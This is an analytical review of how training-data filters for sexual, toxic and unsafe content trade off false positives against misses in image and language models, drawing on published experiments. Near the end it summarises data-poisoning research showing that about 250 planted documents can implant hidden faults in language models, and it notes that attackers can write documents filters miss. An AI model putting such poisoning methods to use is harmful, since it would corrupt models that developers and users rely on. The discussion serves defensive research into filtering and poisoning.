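Stability AI explained why it loosened the filter in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The strict filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The looser filter produced fewer false positives and, the company said, still removed adult content. The release notes, *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022), add that the company had re-examined the assumptions behind 2.0 and consulted LAION-5B's author, but do not specify the assumptions.

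If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the two cut-offs would imply very different values. A cut-off of 0.1 would mean that a miss was 9 times as bad as a wrongful removal, while 0.98 would mean that a wrongful removal was 49 times as bad as a miss. Stability AI was so worried about child abuse that it probably did not hold the second view, and its values are unlikely to have changed that much in 13 days. More likely, the scores were not calibrated and the company had misjudged how many ordinary pictures scored above 0.1. LAION had reported that the classifier was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), but accuracy at one cut-off does not show how many harmless images score above another.

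Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, later tested LAION's classifier on images that they treated as safe. With a cut-off of 0.7, it flagged these shares:

| Image collection | Pictures of women flagged | Pictures of men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Google Conceptual Captions | 18.5% | 0.66% |
| MSCOCO | 5.1% | 0.8% |

The classifier flagged one of the 11,685 pictures without people. The first collection is less carefully curated, so some of its flagged pictures may really have been suggestive, but the gap is also large in the second. Leu and colleagues then masked parts of the flagged pictures to see which areas raised the score. These were mostly faces, particularly women's. In one picture, the classifier responded more to a woman's face than to the man beside her, who was showing much more skin.

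At the stricter cut-off of 0.1, the classifier must flag at least 18.5% of the women in the first collection, and probably many more. This supports Stability AI's account, although neither the company nor the audit measured how many people the filter removed from LAION-5B.

### What users saw

Many users complained about version 2.0, and their complaints mixed together the effects of several changes. Creative Bloq quotes one user who said the filter "got triggered by every other classical painting" and another who believed most of the high-quality images were gone. Users also found it harder to imitate particular artists or draw celebrities. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque attributed those losses to a change in how the model processes text, and attributed only the loss of sexual content to filtering.

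Comparing version 2.0 with its predecessors cannot isolate the filter's effect, because Stability AI also replaced the text encoder (the part that interprets prompts), trained the model from scratch and broadened the dataset. Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 has a similar problem, because 2.1 had more training as well as a looser filter. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands in 2.1 but published no measurements of them. The warning in the 2.0 model card that "faces and people in general may not be generated properly" is poor evidence about the filter, because the same wording appears in the 2.1 card.

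*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on the same set of prompts likely to produce nudity, using software that detects exposed body parts. Detections of women's breasts and of genitalia fell from 134 to 31, while those of buttocks stayed at 18 and those of feet rose from 31 to 46. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that even version 2.0, which used stricter filtering, could produce nudity. The drop in detections of breasts and genitalia is consistent with filtering having partly worked, though the other changes since version 1.4 may have contributed.

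### Correcting the data or moving the threshold

Suppose a filter removes 140 of 1,000 pictures of women, 40 explicit and 100 harmless. Reweighting makes the remaining 860 count as 1,000 and keeps all 40 explicit pictures out. Raising the threshold instead might bring back 80 of the harmless pictures and 10 of the explicit ones. That is worthwhile only if letting in an explicit picture is less than 8 times as bad as removing a harmless one. Neither company published the figures needed to make this comparison for its filter.

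Reweighting also lets the developer justify a stricter threshold. Once the balance between women and men is roughly right, bringing back a harmless picture of a woman only adds variety, so each wrongful removal does less harm.

Reweighting suits a filter that has removed a modest share of a group. If the filter has removed 90%, the remaining pictures need a weight of 10, which is like showing the model each one ten times. That repetition could lead the model to copy them. OpenAI found that DALL·E 2's predecessors sometimes copied training images outright, and that the copied images had many near-duplicates in the data. A developer whose filter has removed most pictures of people would do better to restore some of them, as Stability AI did.

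*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* partly supports OpenAI's argument that forgetting is harder than learning. It describes a way to edit a trained model to stop it drawing nudity. The mildest setting eliminated 83% of nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising objects in the model's other pictures by 7%. The strongest eliminated 92% but reduced accuracy by 34%. Adding harmless pictures later, by contrast, took Stability AI less than a sixth of the training steps it had already used to train the smaller model.

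OpenAI eventually loosened its filters as well. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that it relaxed the broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against drawing women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual pictures, sometimes from innocent prompts, so OpenAI also checked prompts and finished pictures. Such checks can catch some of what the training filter misses when a company runs the model on its own servers, but users who download a model can switch them off. Stability AI therefore had more reason to filter its training data strictly.

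Some developers still prefer to remove too much rather than too little. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset of captioned images, removed any image that at least one of several detectors flagged, accepting more false positives to reduce misses. Together with an earlier check against a vetted list, this removed 2.1% of the images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) confirms that the company still uses safety classifiers on its training data but gives no threshold or removal rate.

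## Toxicity filters and how the trained models behaved

Dodge and colleagues trained no models on their two versions of C4, but other teams have trained language models on text filtered for toxicity, which in this research means rude, insulting, hateful or threatening language. These teams agree that a strict filter makes a model write less toxic text, but they disagree about whether it makes the finished model safer, because a model that has rarely seen abuse may be worse at recognising and refusing it.

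Most of these studies score text with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It was trained on online comments labelled by people, and its score from 0 to 1 estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

### Filtered models in 2021

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained four models on C4, which the word list had already filtered. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained one model on the whole corpus and the other three after removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. Under the cost rule, a cut-off of 0.05 treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

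The team then gave each model the beginnings of sentences from the web and generated 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

| Model | Documents kept | Ordinary prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toxicity filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
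| No toxicity filter on the corpus, but a filter on the output | 100% | 5% | 31% |

On ordinary prompts, each round of stricter filtering reduced the toxicity rate by less than the one before. Removing the first 15% of documents cut the rate by 16 points, removing another 28% cut it by 8, and removing a further 35% cut it by 3. On toxic prompts, the same steps cut it by 24, 7 and 15 points. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, so if the scores are calibrated for web pages, at least 96% of the documents the loosest filter removed were more likely harmless than toxic.

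In the last row, the unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked the first one it rated as safe, or the least toxic if none passed. This worked better than the strictest training filter and removed no documents, but it is possible only while the company runs the model itself.

The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting text in general. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about the same as for a model trained on unfiltered data with less than a third as many parameters. Loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, which a developer might want, but also by 7% on the least toxic. Some of the increase may come from training on only about a fifth of the documents, and training another model on a random fifth would show how much.

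Filtering raised the loss more for text about women than for text about men, although the unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African American English than for those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues had predicted this kind of harm by studying only the corpus. But when people rated the models' continuations of such tweets, filtering lowered average toxicity for both dialects, from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. These ratings cover only 100 samples per model and dialect.

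Human raters found that, after strong detoxification, most continuations scoring above 0.75 for toxicity were harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the threshold to reduce these scores would increasingly be fitting the model to the classifier's mistakes.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found much larger gaps between dialects, but none of their four methods filtered a pretraining corpus. They started with GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI had already trained. One method trained it further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of words as it generated text, and the fourth picked the least toxic of ten outputs.

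One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Without steering, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English tweets as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. The other steering method, at its strongest setting, raised this ratio to almost 400.

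Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Annotators who do not know the dialect often label it as toxic, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so the dialect and mentions of minorities both correlate with toxic labels. A corpus filter trained on the same labels would probably share the bias, but these experiments do not show how much the bias would affect a model trained on the filtered corpus.

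### Recognising toxicity and producing it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how toxic filtered models' text was and how well the models recognised toxicity. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 without its word-list filter, using five thresholds on the Perspective score. Before testing recognition, they trained every model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. The table shows changes relative to the unfiltered model.

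| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

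Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.5 reduced the model's toxic output by over a third, with little loss in its recognition of toxic text. Lowering it further to 0.3 cut toxic output by another 17 points but nearly tripled the loss in recognition. Most of that loss came from two collections of hateful statements designed to be hard for classifiers, on which scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Further training on labelled examples did not make up for what the filtered model had missed.

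The smaller changes are less certain, because the team could train only one model per threshold. Two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by as much as 1.9 points on a single recognition test. But recognition also declined steadily when the team filtered the Pile, another corpus, so filtering probably does weaken recognition slightly.

Toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering partly by shrinking the corpus. The smaller corpus cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data improved question answering. Long documents and books tend to score as more toxic, so a toxicity filter may remove a lot of informative text.

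C4's word list reduced toxic output by 26% but removed 21% of the data, whereas the classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, reduced it nearly as much by removing 14%. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless advised developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, since later training can reduce toxic output.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea behind this advice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant while raising the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25%, and trained two models at each level.

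Their proposed mechanism concerns how a model stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

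where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that a concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares a direction with one. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informality, pushing a model away from toxicity also makes it more formal.

In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. Adding examples of it lowered its entanglement towards the average of about 0.8. In the billion-parameter models, the team measured entanglement only indirectly, by training simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the models' internal activity. Average accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher for a model trained with 25% 4chan text than for one trained on C4 alone, but more parts of the 4chan-trained model yielded especially accurate classifiers.

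The main experiment tested several ways of reducing toxicity after pretraining. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity as it writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models trained on a mixture containing 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are collections of prompts, and lower scores on them mean less toxic output.

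| After pretraining | ToxiGen: C4 / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 / 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
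| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every treatment. DPO raised the loss by 0.11 in both models, so their results after DPO can be compared fairly. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and it rose at higher proportions.

The steering results fit the proposed mechanism less well. If toxicity were less entangled with other concepts in the 4chan model, steering should do less damage to that model's other abilities. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the C4 model. The same setting may push the two models by different amounts, so comparing them at similar losses is fairer. The loss was 2.85 for the 4chan model with medium steering and 2.88 for the C4 model with strong steering.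 At those settings, the 4chan model scored far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts built to extract harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the C4 model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. That gap between the models is 15 prompts and could be due to chance.

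The experiment also lacked a control with harmless forum posts. The 4chan models were trained on more text in total and much more casual writing, either of which might have helped. Adding many abusive forum posts differs from keeping the borderline web pages that a filter would have removed.

Even so, the results matter for the cost rule, because C_FN accounts for anything useful a harmful document teaches. If a company controls how people use its model and trains it well afterwards, some toxic documents may have a negative C_FN, and removing them would be a mistake even with a perfect classifier. But if the company releases the model for download, users can undo steering or further training, so the model's greater toxicity before those steps matters again.

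### Rewriting and tagging instead of deleting

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful document but change how it is presented to the model. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They rewrote text rated 1 to 3 to explain why it was sensitive. For example, a page of postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They used text rated 4 or 5 to make dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned these into moral lessons.

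All the models then received the same kind of safety training and refused nearly every harmful request afterwards. The team next trained them on mathematics problems, since even harmless further training can weaken the effects of safety training, and tested them again. Each row from the third onwards adds to the data in the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average on nine ability tests |
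|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Deletion alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never shown unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. But chance could produce a 5-point difference even with 500 test requests per model, and retraining the same model might also change the result.

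The filter was also very strict, keeping only text with a score of 0. The team took the higher of two classifiers' scores to maximise recall, and acknowledged that this flagged many safe documents. They had rejected one candidate classifier after it gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A filter this strict removes a lot of harmless writing about sensitive subjects, and losing that writing could explain the rise as easily as losing real abuse. Training a model on data with only the documents scoring 4 or 5 removed would help to separate the two explanations.

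In the later rows, rewriting harmful text reduced successful requests by about 10 points compared with deleting it. Refusals and moral lessons reduced them by another 13.6 points, but these are safety training moved to an earlier stage, and a developer could add them to a filtered corpus. These results therefore do not show that harmful text is useful in its original form.

Tagging keeps the original wording. Maini and colleagues inserted a marker at random points in unsafe passages so the model would learn to associate it with such text. As the model writes, a search procedure can discard the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Tagging during pretraining, combined with the other data, reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the marker was introduced only after pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety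 Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also reports that starting such measures early, either at the outset or a fifth of the way through, helped in ordinary use.

Li and colleagues tested an older kind of tagging, in which they labelled training text with its toxicity score and then asked the model for text with a score of 0. This cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 on RealToxicityPrompts.

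*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training, instead of discarding whole documents. The method reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with untreated models, and a much smaller model could identify the tokens.

Deleting toxic sentences from training data can reduce a model's social bias more than rewriting them. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports tests of both methods on small models trained on BabyLM, a corpus meant to be closer in size to the language a child encounters. About 3.4% of its sentences were toxic or hateful. Having a large model rewrite them reduced the trained models' social bias only a little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced the large model's own biases. Deleting them reduced bias significantly but slightly harmed performance.

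The researchers also tried deleting the same number of harmless sentences instead. Performance fell by a similar amount, but bias did not fall as much. The reduction in bias therefore came from removing toxic text, while the loss of performance came from having less text. The larger studies should have included this control. The result does not directly contradict the one from Maini and colleagues, because bias is different from complying with harmful requests.

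### Attitudes and facts

O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter removed text related to biological weapons, reject the idea that the two 2025 studies also undermine the case for filtering out dangerous knowledge. On that view, if models need bad examples to behave well, they may also need to learn about such weapons in order to refuse questions about them. The researchers accept that exposure to bad examples may help with tendencies such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. But a scientific fact is precise and appears in only a small share of documents, so they suspect that a filter can keep a model from learning it.

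They also retested filtered models from Maini and colleagues and found that these were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting harmful further training. A few examples in the prompt could also make the filtered models misbehave. These results agree with the original finding that deleting toxic text is a weak safeguard, but they do not show that keeping the text makes a model safer.

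*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests why the two cases might differ. A model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. Toxic language mostly uses ordinary words, so the model has to judge how a speaker is using them, and it may need to have seen examples of abuse to do that.

Supporters of exposure have found a similar pattern in training data about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* notes that its helpful documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. The paper agrees with the 2025 studies on toxic text but still recommends filtering out especially harmful material. It also recommends adding more good examples and giving context for bad ones.

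A trained model's ability to recognise abuse may be partly separable from its ability to produce it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models produced far fewer harmful answers after the weights most involved in generating them were removed, but could still largely detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. A developer might therefore train on toxic text and later remove much of the model's ability to write it. However, further training on harmful examples largely restored that ability, and the experiment does not show whether a model can learn to recognise harm without training on harmful text.

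Filtering is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model whose developer filtered harmful and sexual content from the corpus and then added safety training. The report does not compare the model with an unfiltered version, so it cannot show whether the filter helped.

### Experiments that would decide it

The most useful experiment would filter the same web corpus at several thresholds, including one that removes only clear abuse, and train a model on each version. Each filtered model would have a partner trained on the same corpus minus an equal amount of harmless text, similar in subject and style to what the filter removed. All the models would then get identical safety training. If exposure to abuse helps, the filtered models should be worse than their partners at recognising abuse and refusing harmful requests. If they do equally well, wrongful removals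 or a smaller corpus probably caused the earlier drops in performance.

Model size also matters, because every model in these experiments was small by current standards. The mixture with 10% 4chan text contained roughly 2 billion tokens from the forum. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.02% contamination would leave as many toxic tokens. If a model needs a certain amount of abusive text to learn the concept, a large corpus will contain enough even after strict filtering. If it needs a certain proportion, strict filtering could cause problems at any size. Experiments with models of several sizes would show which is true if one series kept the amount fixed and another kept the proportion fixed.

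Researchers could test the distinction between attitudes and facts by removing toxic text from one copy of a corpus, text about dangerous biology from a second and both from a third, then attacking the resulting models in the same ways. O'Brien and colleagues would expect the models trained without the biology text to resist attempts to extract that information, and those trained without toxic text to remain easy to provoke into abuse. If filtering worked equally well in both cases, or failed equally, their explanation would be wrong.

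## How much damage the missed items do

The cost rule assumes that C_FN is the same for every miss. If so, cutting a corpus's contamination from 10% to 9% would do as much good as cutting it from 1% to zero. Researchers can check this by training otherwise identical models on corpora with different shares of harmful items and plotting the models' behaviour against contamination. The slope of the curve at a given contamination level shows how much damage one more miss would do.

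### Image models trained on 0% to 9.6% unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, started with 7.94 million captioned images. A safety classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe, mostly because they showed weapons, nudity, violence or sex. The team trained one 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on this corpus and another on the corpus without the unsafe images. For two more models, they added copies of unsafe images to raise the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%. All four models had the same settings and number of training steps. LlavaGuard then judged 10,000 images from each model. Nine in ten of the prompts were adversarial, meaning they were likely to produce unsafe images, so the rates of unsafe images are far higher than most users would see.

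| Unsafe images in the corpus | Unsafe pictures generated | Rise per extra percentage point of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 3.3 points |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.3 points |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.2 points |

When unsafe images make up between 5% and 9.6% of this corpus, removing one percentage point of them (about 80,000 images) lowers unsafe output by about 0.2 points. Below 1.2%, removing the same number lowers it by 3.3 points, about 17 times as much. The effect seems to be largest right next to zero. On a subset of 4,000 prompts, 18.4% of the images from a model trained with 0.6% contamination were unsafe, compared with 15.6% for the clean model and 20.0% for the 1.2% model.

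The figure of 17 is rough because the 0.9-point difference between the two most contaminated corpora could be chance, and the clean model's results vary a lot between training runs. When the team trained five versions of the clean model from different random starting points, their average rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, compared with 21.6% to 22.0% for five versions of the model trained on 1.2% contaminated data. Some of these numbers may be copying errors, since the first row and first column of the published grid are identical. A separate retraining supports the overall pattern, with rates of 15.6%, 19.7% and 25.8% at contamination levels of 0%, 1.2% and 9.6%.

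The duplicates could also have flattened the curve, though one comparison suggests they didn't. All the corpora from 1.2% upwards contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, and a corpus with 800,000 different ones might have made the model worse. For the comparison, the team trained a model for the same number of steps on a random million images, of which 12,100 were unsafe. The training data had an eighth as many different unsafe images, each used eight times as often, and the model's rate was 21.5%, close to the 20.6% for the full corpus.

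### Share, number and exposure

The million-image corpus had the same share of unsafe images as the full corpus but far fewer of them, and models trained on the two behaved about the same. The team also put all 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of a million, which raised the share to 9.6% and the rate of unsafe pictures to 26.2%. The share therefore matters more than the number of unsafe images, at least in corpora of a million images or more. When the corpus had only 100,000 images, 1.2% of them unsafe, the rate was 23.5%, perhaps because such a small corpus lacks variety.

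In these models, a higher share of unsafe images also meant more total exposure to them, because each model saw 25.6 million images, counting repeats, whatever the size of its corpus. About 310,000 of those were unsafe at 1.2% contamination, and about 2.5 million at 9.6%. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0.6% model for twice as long, which gave it as much exposure to unsafe images as the 1.2% model. Its rate barely moved, from 18.4% to 18.8%, which suggests that the share matters rather than total exposure. However, they tested this on only one model, and the remaining gap between its 18.8% and the 1.2% model's 20.0% is small enough to be chance.

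If the damage depends on the missed items' share of the corpus, a filter with a given recall protects a model equally well whether the corpus has one million images or eight million.

### Damage that ordinary use does not reveal

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures, with no upward trend as contamination rose. On adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the clean corpus to 22.8%, 28.2% and 29.2% for the others. C_FN therefore depends on how often people try to misuse the model. If 1 request in 100 is adversarial, removing the unsafe images from the original corpus prevents about 450 unsafe pictures per million requests. If half of all requests are adversarial, it prevents about 22,000.

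Damage to language models can be hidden in a similar way. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on recipes, 10% to 30% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. Mixing in harmless recipes could suppress misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes. They did so more often as the share of harmful recipes increased. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that the missed items did no damage.

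The damage also differs by type of content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in Friedrich and colleagues' original corpus but accounted for 0.8 points of the 4-point rise in unsafe output. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points, about three times as much per image as weapons. A single threshold for all unsafe content does not reflect that difference.

### What remains at zero, and what fine-tuning undoes

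Even a model trained on the clean corpus drew unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. Unsafe images that LlavaGuard had missed could explain some of this, so the team built a stricter corpus from images that four classifiers all labeled safe. With this corpus, the rate fell to 13.6%.

The stricter filter removed another 1.15 million images, or 384,000 for each point of improvement, compared with 24,000 for LlavaGuard alone. Only 7% of those additional images were flagged by at least two of the three additional classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the remaining unsafe pictures come largely from the model's ability to combine harmless things it has learned. Replacing the part that interprets prompts with one trained for safety lowered the rate for the clean corpus from 16.6% to 9.6%, a bigger improvement than removing all the unsafe images from the original corpus.

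Nearly all of these experiments used synthetic images made by other image generators. The team trained one model on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard classified as safe, and 23.1% of the pictures it generated were unsafe. They did not train models on real images with higher contamination, so the shape of the curve for ordinary web data is unknown.

Finally, the team fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. All the models became less safe, and the curve changed shape. The last column below is calculated from the rates after fine-tuning.

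| Unsafe images in the original corpus | Unsafe pictures before fine-tuning | Unsafe pictures after fine-tuning | Rise per extra percentage point, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 1.1 points |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 0.9 points |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 0.5 points |

The clean model's advantage over the 1.2% model shrank from 4 points to 1.3. The curve was now only about twice as steep near zero as at the top, down from 17 times. A developer who plans further training, or who lets users download and train the model, would overestimate the value of removing the last unsafe images if they measured the curve before that training.

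### When a fixed number is enough

For some harms, the number of harmful documents seems to matter more than their share. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a training corpus to give the model a hidden fault. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that about 250 planted documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

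The faults were narrow, and the team did not test whether they would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text weakened one of them.

By contrast, models memorise missed private information less well when the corpus is larger. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating some of them up to 256 times. Models of the same size memorised the text less well from the larger corpus, although both contained the same number of copies.

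Model size cannot explain the disagreement. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed, and they still found that the number of planted documents determined the outcome. Perhaps ordinary text does little to counteract a narrow planted fault, while details about many other people make it harder for a model to learn one person's.

When the model sees a missed item also matters. Wei and colleagues found that a model forgot inserted text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorised text from the last quarter better than text spread throughout. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar pattern for documents about AI systems behaving badly. On one measure, the team's main model trained with extra documents of this kind gave misaligned answers 51% of the time, compared with 67% when the team added them midway and 74% when it added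 them in a late stage. Late stages are usually short, so the documents may also have made up a larger share of the text there. Still, both results support using a lower threshold for data that a model sees near the end of training.

### What each shape means for a threshold

If C_FN changes with contamination, the cost rule still works for a single document, but a developer has to use C_FN at the current contamination level. Tuning the threshold step by step can then fail. Suppose a developer would give up 100,000 harmless images to lower unsafe output by one point, and three successive thresholds would reduce contamination from 9.6% to 5%, 1.2% and zero. The reductions in unsafe output below are Friedrich and colleagues' results before fine-tuning, and the numbers of harmless images lost are invented.

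| Change in contamination | Reduction in unsafe output | Value in harmless images | Harmless images lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% to 5% | 0.9 points | 90,000 | 150,000 | −60,000 |
| 5% to 1.2% | 4.9 points | 490,000 | 250,000 | +240,000 |
| 1.2% to 0% | 4.0 points | 400,000 | 350,000 | +50,000 |

A developer who lowers the threshold one step at a time, and stops when a step brings no net gain, would stop immediately and miss a total gain of 230,000. This cannot happen with a constant C_FN and a typical ROC curve, because each step brings a smaller gain than the one before. When harm levels off at high contamination, the developer has to compare very strict thresholds with no filter at all, as well as with the next threshold up.

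Similarly, a filter that catches half of the unsafe images achieves only about a tenth of the possible improvement if 9.6% of the corpus was unsafe before filtering, but over a third if 1.2% was. Catching the last few unsafe images is not always worthwhile, though. Each one caught brings a larger improvement, but marginal precision is also lowest at that point, as it was with the four-classifier filter.

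If a fixed number of documents is enough to cause harm, the developer has to work out how many the filter will leave behind. To leave fewer than M harmful documents in a corpus of N documents, the filter needs

recall > 1 − M / (base rate × N).

Suppose that 1 document in 100,000 is harmful and that 250 are enough to do the damage.

| Documents in the corpus | Harmful documents | Recall needed | Misses at 95% recall |
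|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 | over 75% | 50 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | over 97.5% | 500 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | over 99.75% | 5,000 |

A filter with 95% recall is safe for the smallest corpus but useless for the other two, even though contamination after filtering is the same in all three. Larger corpora therefore need stricter filters. Average recall may also be misleading, because an attacker can write documents the filter is likely to miss.

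In practice, the developer does not know the critical number. Suppose it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Each of the first 1,000 misses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that causes the damage, so C_FN is a thousandth of the total damage and the ordinary cost rule applies again. Misses beyond the first 1,000 do no further damage, so a filter that reduces 100,000 harmful documents to 5,000 does not reduce the damage.

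Some harms may grow slowly at first, which would justify a looser filter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a model's general ability to predict clean text. The relative increase in its perplexity was roughly

Δ = C × εᵃ,

where ε is the corrupted share of the corpus and C and a are constants fitted to the data. The damage from a little more corruption is proportional to εᵃ⁻¹. If a is less than 1, this is greatest near zero contamination, and the last misses matter most. If a is greater than 1, it shrinks towards nothing, and they hardly matter. Halder and colleagues prove that a would generally be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, but in their experiments it was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

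### Which harms follow which shape

Nudity and sexual images fit the levelling-off curve best, because in Friedrich and colleagues' tests the model's output of them followed contamination more closely than in any other category. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship, perhaps because they depend more on context than on what a picture contains. A model may need a minimum number of training images before it can produce a recognisable likeness. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) describes a method for estimating this minimum for a celebrity or an art style.

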